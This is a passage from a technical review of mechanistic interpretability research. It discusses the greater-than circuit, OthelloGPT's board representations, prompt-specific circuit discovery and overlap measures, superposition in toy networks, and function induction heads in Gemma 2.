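The circuit therefore works on more than one sentence, but "greater-than" is too broad a name for it. The last three rows suggest that the shortcut is mainly in what activates the circuit. Prompts that look like a range of years activate it even when the range runs backwards, but a prompt that states the comparison in words does not.

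It is less clear what the circuit does once it is on. Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron in MLP 10 compares two years, although the ten most important neurons together roughly do. The inputs to these MLPs represent the years in order, as a general method might need. But removing the year information that a linear function can extract from the heads' output lowered the score only to 0.647. The researchers say the circuit could be a lookup table of later years for each start year, and place it between memorization and generalization.

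Other researchers have confirmed parts of the circuit. On 100 of the original prompts, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) measured 72% for the circuit and 84% for the full model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* traced a single prompt with a different method and also arrived at MLP 10 and head 9.1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a different set of heads that scores 0.761 with all MLPs kept, compared with 0.768 for the original heads, so the list of heads isn't unique. These checks help establish where the computation happens, but they all used the original template or something close to it, so they can't show whether it is a general comparison.

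### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. Those opposing discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves, and its top predicted move is legal more than 99% of the time.

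*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence that the network keeps track of the board. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Linear probes were poor at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but from the end of layer 4 onwards they were over 99% accurate at classifying them as "mine", "yours" or empty. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's predicted moves. The claim that OthelloGPT represents the board is therefore well supported.

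Closer study found that the network uses many local rules instead of applying the rules of Othello as a person would. For example, if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 1.421 pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by training a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activity from yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest may depend on longer conditions or follow no such rule. Other researchers have found circuits in OthelloGPT that pass on changes of ownership from move to move without using local rules.

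They also ran the ablation test described above. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that make it legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and zero-ablated the neurons whose trees respond to one of them. They then compared positions where only the ablated pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did. They left out squares near the centre, where the results were less clean. The move's probability fell by 0.062 in the first kind of position and by 0.031 in the second. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first kind and 8% of the second.

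The damage is selective, which would be unexpected if the model used a single shared procedure. But the ratio between the two conditions ranges from 2 to 10 depending on the measure, and most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also predict these moves. Self-repair could contribute too, but they did not measure it.

### Same next moves, different boards

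A model can predict legal Othello moves without treating different move sequences that reach the same board as equivalent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model allows the same continuations after different openings that lead to one position, and whether it distinguishes openings that lead to different positions. An OthelloGPT trained on synthetic games and one trained on championship games looked similar when scored by legal next moves or by probes, but on the new tests the synthetic model did well and the championship model did badly. When the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with other legal moves, the synthetic model still produced near-perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately.

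Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan showed the same pattern. A model trained on shortest routes chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases. But when researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns with the legal turns it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Models trained on random routes were much less affected, probably because random routes cover more of the map, just as random games cover more Othello positions.

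Even the synthetic OthelloGPT isn't exact. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 99% figure, which counts only whether the most likely move is legal. Late positions may be harder because there are more changes of colour to track, or because local rules fail on unusual boards. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the illegal moves occur where a known rule is missing or wrong, which would directly test the local-rule account.

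### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, which might suggest that it had learned those laws.

"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" took a transformer pretrained to predict planetary orbits, fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. It found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison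 model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The paper concludes that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules for different parts of the data.

This is good evidence that learning to predict orbits accurately didn't give the network a reusable law of gravity, but weaker evidence about how it makes those predictions. Nobody examined the network's internals for rules, and Kepler's geometric description of orbits also predicts positions well without using force. The force test may also have been unfairly hard, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the trajectories may contain little information about one of the masses in Newton's formula.

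The same paper tested five types of network trained on Othello. One type, Mamba, doesn't use attention. When the researchers fine-tuned it to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. In a separate test, all five types gave more similar answers for two different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. Next-move training taught these networks enough about the board to choose a move, but not necessarily more. Their top move was legal about 90% of the time, less often than the original OthelloGPT's, so the result may not apply to it.

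### An algorithm in all but name?

A complete set of local rules might be the algorithm itself. A program that checks whether an Othello move is legal loops over directions and distances. A network that did all of those checks at once would look like a collection of unrelated rules. By my count of every direction and line length, there are 960 patterns of discs that can make one of the 60 playable squares legal. A network with an accurate detector for each would never output an illegal move, and one short sentence would describe all 960 detectors.

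The argument fails if the rules miss some inputs or activate on inputs where they shouldn't, and the cases above differ on both points. The OthelloGPT trained on random games comes close to full coverage, since it handles moves it would not have made. The championship model's rules work only for the kind of game in its training data. The greater-than circuit's rules may well cover every pair of years, but they also activate for BC dates, where they shouldn't.

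A set of rules can be an algorithm even if it works for only one size of input. OthelloGPT has no detectors for a larger board, but the modular addition network can't add modulo 127 either, and its method is still an algorithm. Specialized neurons can also carry out a common method, as 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do when they together compute remainders.

The remaining difference is that OthelloGPT's training has to get more things right separately. In the addition network, five frequencies produce every answer, so a fault in one of them would show up almost everywhere. In OthelloGPT, ablating the neurons for one pattern mostly affects the positions that contain it. A detector for a rare pattern could therefore be wrong while the others work, and average performance over ordinary games would hardly change. Testing a sample of inputs is much better evidence about all inputs when one procedure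 handles them all.

Some game-playing networks seem to go beyond local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero internally represents its best future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions. A network that only matched patterns on the current board would not need to represent later moves.

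## Circuits that change with the prompt

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for the name puzzle in GPT-2 small, and most circuit studies also report one circuit per task. This assumes that the model handles every prompt in a task the same way. A high faithfulness score can't confirm that assumption. Rai and colleagues showed that a single search can merge the circuits of two unrelated tasks and still score well on both. A better check is to find separate circuits for separate prompts and compare them, but the comparison is hard to interpret because circuits also differ when nothing important about the prompt has changed.

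### Finding a circuit for one prompt

Automated methods usually treat a model as a graph. Attention heads and MLPs are the nodes, and an edge connects two components if the later one reads what the earlier one writes. Researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the answer. An edge's score is the change in performance when only that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.

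Testing edges one at a time is slow, so a common method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates all the scores together:

$$a_e \approx (e - e')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_e M\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the edge's values on the original and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are their token embeddings, and $M$ is the model's performance. The sum averages $M$'s sensitivity to the edge over $m$ steps between the two prompts.

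To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges, usually enough to recover at least 80% of the model's behaviour. To find a circuit for a single prompt, they use the edge scores from that prompt alone.

Averaging edge scores can hide differences between prompts. Suppose edge A scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the reverse, and edge C scores 0.3 on all of them. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so a circuit made of the two highest-scoring edges contains A and B, although no prompt uses both. Something similar happened in the merged circuit for addition and box questions, where 28% of the edges were in both tasks' separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

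But averaging over prompts also removes noise. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) compared the two approaches on the name puzzle, keeping 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A circuit found from one prompt recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while the circuit found from the dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the practice of scoring edges one by one, which ignores how edges combine.

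In one case, the circuit found from a prompt failed on that prompt, but circuits found from paraphrases of it worked. Wu and Barez based a sampling method on this observation. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method found circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges that recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average. Plain EAP-IG had needed about a quarter of the edges in Llama 3.2 1B to beat random selection on the astronomy questions. A single-prompt circuit can therefore be poor or very large because the search failed, and two prompts can yield different circuits for the same reason.

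The usual faithfulness ratio is also unreliable on single prompts. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's gain over the corrupted score is 0.26 and the model's is 0.12, so the ratio is about 2.2, which is meaningless as a share of performance recovered. Wu and Barez instead divide the difference between the circuit's and the model's scores by the gap between the model's scores on the two prompts. They subtract the result from 1 and set negative values to 0. Here the difference is 0.14 and the gap is 0.12, so the score is 0.

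### What an overlap score means

The standard measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a model needs edges a, b and c, plus either d or e, which do the same job. One search returns {a, b, c, d} and another returns {a, b, c, e}. The two circuits share three of the five distinct edges, so their overlap is 0.6, although both work equally well.

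The score also depends on circuit size. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one has an overlap of only 0.5. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share $p$ of all edges, they overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 when $p$ is 5% and 0.18 when $p$ is 30%.

### The name puzzle on altered prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt with ACC++, a method that needs no corrupted prompt. ACC++ starts from the heads that write the answer and traces what makes each one attend where it does. It uses singular value decomposition to split the head's QK circuit into paired directions. A *signal* is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by their contribution to the head's attention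 and removes them, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the edges into that head, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It doesn't trace what made an MLP send a signal.

The dataset had 3,000 prompts, with 100 examples for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in one order ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and second in the other ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by overlap. They counted two edges as the same only if they used the same components and the same direction.

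The three models they tested gave three different patterns:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- In Gemma 2 2B, several clusters cut across both name order and wording.

In GPT-2 small, prompts that differ only in their names and objects produced similar circuits, so the tracing there isn't mostly noise. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt, but less stable tracing could also explain the Gemma results.

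The most typical circuits from GPT-2's two clusters both include name mover head 9.9, but the combined signals it receives at "to" in the two circuits have a negative cosine similarity. When the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". In ordinary text, this signal is also active on tokens such as the 2 in a list of numbered variables. When the answer comes first, the signals seem to reflect more general cues about parallel structure.

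This is good evidence that the name movers receive different inputs, but weaker evidence for two mechanisms. Wang and colleagues had found that the signal steering the name movers mainly carries the position of the repeated name, which by definition differs between the two orders. A single mechanism could also produce a negative similarity by sending opposite values of one position variable. The verbal descriptions suggest a bigger difference, but a language model wrote them. In a wider test on GPT-2 small, a second model used such descriptions to tell a signal's strongest examples from random text. Its median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 63% of the signals passed a significance test, and in Gemma only 31% did.

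Comparing signals can also show that two circuits are more alike than they look. Head 3.2 in one of GPT-2's typical circuits receives nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the other. An overlap score would count these heads as different, though they may have the same function. But in Pythia, a small change in wording seems to add a step. "Commuting to the station" adds an extra "to" to the sentence, and the circuit for that wording uses head 4.5 to mark the later "to".

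Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of the puzzle works on another. They built seven versions and used 600 prompts from each to search for a circuit. They then ran each circuit, which had 5% of the model's edges, on 200 new prompts from a related version. Related versions differed in complexity (such as two or three people), syntax or subject matter. Both circuits worked on the other version in only 3 of the 21 pairs tested across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One circuit did in 14 pairs, and neither did in 4.

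The one-way results don't necessarily mean the mechanisms differ, because a circuit for a harder version may contain everything needed for an easier one. The four complete failures are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. But Rai and colleagues accounted for noise only by resampling the test prompts, not for the possibility that a new search might have returned a different circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the published circuit for the name puzzle failed systematically on some types of harmless input.

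### The same puzzle in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the puzzle into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for all four languages used mostly the same heads and MLPs. The circuits again grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped only by language. Components that work in several languages therefore seem to receive partly language-specific signals.

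The researchers also found that circuits differed more between languages that are themselves more different. Circuit differences correlated with differences in syntax at 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma, and with distance in the language family tree at 0.88 and 0.84. However, the four languages make only six pairs, three of which include English. The other three languages are closely related, so a single contrast between English and the rest could produce most of these correlations.

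### Consistent components, inconsistent neurons

Rai and colleagues ran the same swap test on other tasks. Counting the name puzzle, they compared 136 pairs of versions. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. On the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked in both directions. Edge overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

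Because researchers can't know in advance which differences between prompts matter, Rai and colleagues also proposed splitting a dataset automatically. They group prompts with similar edge scores, without labels, then search for one circuit per group. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on different subsets of the prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because single-prompt scores can be noisy.

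Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent circuits are across ordinary prompts. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks, including addition, the name puzzle and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. When they scored components with EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit.

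When they repeated this with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components, the median fell to 3.9%. The same large components recur across prompts but most of the neurons inside them do not, so whether a task has one circuit depends on the size of the parts being compared.

The large components recur across tasks as well. Ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. Much of each circuit consists of MLP blocks shared by every task. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Neuron circuits were far more specific, since ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's.

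Some of the inconsistency among neurons must come from the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second attribution method, RelP. Changing the method changed the component circuits more than changing the task did. The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Different circuits, same computation

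Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that structural differences between circuits are often artefacts of the search. In their copying task, the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again, and must then produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. For each of five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, they ran three searches per condition, each on fresh data, which gave 75 circuits.

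The search used ACDC, which goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. In the example with interchangeable edges d and e, removing d has no effect as long as e is present, so ACDC removes d, and e becomes essential. A small difference in the data can make it remove e instead. Backup heads provide this kind of redundancy, so a search has many correct answers.

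The circuits showed some signs of specializing by word frequency. Those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032, and even two searches on the same band gave quite different circuits, which overlapped by only 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B.

The researchers then swapped circuits between bands. They started with the core of edges that the searches had selected in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose in that band and in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 in the original band and by 0.733 in the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the other models, 81% to 96% transferred. The apparently specialized edges were also unstable, since only 1% to 2% appeared in all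 three searches. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the accuracy that the core alone lacked.

In the four larger models, swapping the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands made the output follow the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and donors from the same band did no better.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits keeping more edges. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits again transferred well, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

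The study shows that a difference between circuits isn't enough to establish a difference in mechanism. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses one mechanism for both name orders, because word frequency is a much milder change than sentence structure, and copying requires the same procedure whether the words are rare or common. Since ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, the study also couldn't detect specialization by position, which is what seems to matter in the name puzzle.

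### Rewording the prompt against resampling the data

A change of wording matters only if it alters the circuit more than a new sample of prompts does. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide this baseline for tasks in which a model grades a text on a scale from 1 to 5. They randomly split each dataset into two halves, found a circuit from each, and measured the overlap of the top 100 edges. They averaged the result over 10 splits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the overlaps were:

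| What the model judges | Split-half overlap |
|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 75.6% |
| How similar two sentences are | 75.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7% |
| Customer reviews | 59.2% |
| Quality of a model's answers | 43.5% |

Chance would give an overlap of less than 7%. An overlap of 60% between two wordings would suggest a real change in the circuit for the grammar task, but it would be above the baseline for judging answers.

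When Feldhus and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. They conclude that the circuits are robust to wording. This is reasonable for large effects, but if circuits from two samples of the same prompts share less than half of their edges, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of wording.

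Changing the answer format had a clearer effect. When Gemma 3 12B judged grammar on the rating scale and then with a yes-or-no answer, only 3 of the 17 attention heads that the researchers analysed belonged to both circuits. Nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit.

### Separating real dependence from an unstable search

Swapping circuits between prompts is the most direct test, but the result depends on what the swap keeps. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outputs, not just the selected edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the core circuit of Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. A test this lenient would let almost any circuit pass on almost any prompt and make real differences hard to see.

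The test must also be able to detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used their attention heads for copying and their MLPs for the table. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and swap tests on those six:

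| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying and memorized table | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

When the mechanisms really differed, overlap fell far below its baseline and none of the benefit transferred. Overlap alone would have been misleading, because 0.366 looks low until compared with 0.385. But the two rules in this control are very different, and a language model's methods for two similar prompts might be much harder to tell apart.

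Swapping signals can show more than swapping components, because a model can use the same components for two prompt formats without their signals being interchangeable. Feldhus and colleagues took the components shared by the rating and classification circuits and copied their activity from a highly rated example into a prompt that asked for a category. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this changed the answer to the positive label in 99.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 4.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.0% in Qwen2.5-14B.

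For the name puzzle, Franco and colleagues compared signals between the name orders and Rai and colleagues swapped circuits between them, but nobody seems to have combined the two tests. A decisive experiment would find several circuits for each name order from separate samples, then run each circuit on new prompts of both orders, keeping only its selected edges. If GPT-2 small has one mechanism with a position variable, circuits should transfer between the orders about as well as between samples of the same order, and replacing the position signal with its value from the other order should redirect the name movers to the other name. If there are two mechanisms, transfer between the orders should be clearly worse, and replacing the position signal alone shouldn't be enough to redirect the name movers.

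## Which of these effects appear in small trained networks

A pretrained language model differs from the addition network in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference produces backup heads or copy suppression. Small networks allow a better test because researchers can train two that differ in a single factor. If the effect appears when they add the factor and disappears when they remove it, the factor is enough to produce the effect at that scale, though a language model might produce it for another reason. Several of the experiments below test only one of these two conditions.

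### Dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the redundancy in GPT-2 small. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) varied the dropout rate from 0 to 90% in small MLPs with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. They trained the networks on three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even.

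The researchers trained an SAE on each network and counted its *effective features*. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activity in the dictionary, the count is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four equally active entries give $F = 4$. If one entry has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, $F$ is 2.6, because weak entries count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the network represents more features than it could without overlap.

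$F$ fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to half, and most sharply in the narrow networks. Marshall and Kirchner found in 2024 that dropout makes networks spread each feature over several neurons, so that the feature survives when some of them are off. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this spreading leaves room for fewer features, but they did not test this directly. Accuracy also fell as dropout rose, so the networks may instead have failed to learn some features.

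The number of dictionary entries can't reveal redundancy, because a feature needs one entry whether it is on one neuron or spread over four. A direct test would ablate neurons one at a time and then together, as Gong and colleagues did with heads in GPT-2 small. A positive result would show redundancy but not self-repair, which also requires other components to change their output when one fails.

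### Features that are usually absent

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model that shows when superposition pays. It squeezes a list of features $f$ into a smaller number of neurons $x$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b).$$

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

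Two features can share one neuron if the first pushes it up and the second pushes it down, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. When both are present with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the neuron's value is 0.5, and the network outputs 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Alternatively, the network can use the neuron only for the first feature and always output the second's average.

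We can work out which option is better. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the second has importance $\omega$ relative to the first. Sharing has an expected loss of $(1+\omega)p^2/6$, and giving the neuron to the first feature has a loss of $\omega(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is better when $p < 4\omega/(2+5\omega)$:

| Importance of the second feature | Sharing is better if each feature is present less than |
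|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of the time |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Superposition therefore needs rarely active features, and an unimportant feature must be rarer still to earn a share of a neuron.

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small networks with 20 features and 5 neurons. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, and the probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% across the networks. As features became rarer, the number represented per neuron rose from about one to about four. The networks differed only in how often features were present, so those with common features serve as a comparison for those with rare ones.

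In each of these models, all features were equally common, whereas concepts in text differ enormously in frequency. Michaud and colleagues used long-tailed frequencies in the simulation described in "Rare and weak features", but they simulated how a dictionary divides its entries, not how a network learns from such data.

Networks that sort or reverse a short sequence have no rarely active features, because they use every position on every input. Bereska and colleagues compressed such networks by forcing their activity through fewer and fewer dimensions. Some were trained from scratch, and others came from Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights. Both kinds settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than that, performance degraded and then collapsed, and the number of features per dimension never rose above 1.

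This measure gives a very different result for a language model. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in their text but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. Neither number is directly comparable with the toy results, because the count depends on the SAE. On the parity tasks, $F$ kept growing with dictionary size under a weak sparsity penalty but leveled off under a stronger one.

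The amount of training matters too. In a small MLP that learned addition modulo 53, $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Bereska and colleagues think the network first stored its training examples in many overlapping features, then replaced them with a compact rule. If so, even an addition network is more like a language model early in training.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

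Some of the mess seen in language models may come from the SAE used to study them. Chanin and colleagues tested this without a trained network, using synthetic activations built from two perpendicular features, so they knew exactly what the SAE should find. An SAE with one dictionary entry mixed the two features when they were correlated, as described in "Rare and weak features".

A dictionary with two entries found both features correctly, whether they occurred together more or less often than chance. A stronger sparsity penalty also removed the mixing when the features were weakly and positively correlated. It didn't help when the correlation was negative, because mixing in a negative amount of the second feature never makes the entry active more often.

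A wider dictionary doesn't fully solve the problem, because a two-entry dictionary shows absorption instead if the second feature can occur only when the first does. A narrow dictionary can also go wrong when the features are independent. In that case, the single entry matched the first feature, but the SAE's constant offset pointed along the second, with a size of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency.

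These results show a source of distortion that would affect any network with more features than the dictionary has entries, but they don't explain why the reconstruction error in language models levels off as dictionaries grow.

### Depth, normalization and uncertain text

The addition network lacks self-repair partly because its four heads are all in a single layer, so none can compensate when another fails, and partly because it has no final normalization to rescale the output. A deeper network could compensate without training on natural text. Garg and Beck's 10-layer network for number sequences may have done this when it kept most of its accuracy without some of its heads. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* tracks a self-repair score while toy models train.

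Heads that suppress copying probably need training data in which copying is sometimes wrong. McDougall and colleagues relate copy suppression to *anti-induction*, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and lowers the logit of the token that came next. They scored heads from several model families on both behaviours, using repeated random tokens to measure anti-induction. Among heads that showed both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 of GPT-2 small ranked highest on each.

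When random tokens repeat, copying is always right, so the head lowers the correct answer, as it does in the name puzzle. It keeps the behaviour it learned from its training text even where that behaviour is unhelpful. Training a network only on repeated random tokens would not encourage such a head to form. Training small language models on mixtures of reliable and unreliable repetition would test this, but McDougall and colleagues did not run that experiment. They leave why these heads form to later research and suggest looking at checkpoints of existing models, for instance to see whether the heads appear when other heads begin to copy.

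The closest thing to a controlled comparison for entropy neurons is Stolfo and colleagues' pair of Pythia-160M models, which differ only in dropout. Both are ordinary language models, and dropout doesn't seem to be the most important factor. An entropy neuron needs a final normalization to act through, and training has to reward its effect.

Researchers could put LayerNorm before the addition network's output and replace some of the training answers with random ones. However, if every problem had the same share of random answers, the network could build one fixed level of confidence into its weights. A neuron that adjusts confidence would help only if some problems were noisier than others, as some contexts are in natural text, and the network could distinguish the noisier problems.

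### Several tasks at once

Language models can combine skills on a task they have probably never practised. If we give one the examples "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then "3+3=", it can either do ordinary addition and answer 6 or notice that each answer is one too high and answer 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on this off-by-one addition task. All six learned the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. The researchers excluded problems whose answer already appeared in the examples, so the models couldn't succeed by copying.

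They traced the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B on single-digit numbers, where accuracy was 33% with 4 examples and 86% with 16. They compared the off-by-one prompt with an ordinary addition prompt and used path patching to find which heads carried the difference. Ye and colleagues describe three steps:

1. At each "=" in the examples, the model drafts the ordinary sum. When the next token is 3 instead of 2, *previous token heads* at that token attend back to the "=" and record the discrepancy.
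2. At the last "=", *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the examples and retrieve the discrepancy. They write it to the residual stream as an instruction to add 1.
3. A few *consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine the available information into the final answer.

Function induction heads have the same two-part structure as ordinary induction heads, but they copy an operation instead of a token. Ablating the six function induction heads reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads made little difference.

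The function induction heads add 1 only in combination. If the ordinary answer is 6, head 39.7 raises the logit of 7, head 32.1 raises all digits above 6, head 24.9 lowers 6, and head 28.6 lowers 5. Together they favour 7. To confirm this, Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to the model's activity on the prompt "2=2, 3=", which only requires repeating a number. This shifted the model towards 4.

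Ablating the same heads also hurt performance on off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions where every answer is shifted by one letter, a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, and addition in base 8.

In base 8, the mechanism acts as a shortcut. 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 but 43 in base 8, so adding 2 to the base 10 sum gives the right answer. That correction applies only when the units carry. For example, 60 + 16 is 76 in both bases. When no carry was needed, Gemma correctly left the sum unchanged in 93 of 100 cases. When a carry was needed, it made the right correction in only 14 to 16 of 100 cases, depending on the type of carry.

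The circuit also contains consolidation heads that work against the answer. Together, they raise the ordinary sum and lower the off-by-one answer, the reverse of what the function induction heads do. Several pairs of neighbouring heads, such as 38.6 and 38.7, also oppose each other. Gemma 2 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this sharing may encourage the opposition. Training small networks with and without the sharing would be a simple test, but the paper doesn't include one.

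### What small networks did with the same task

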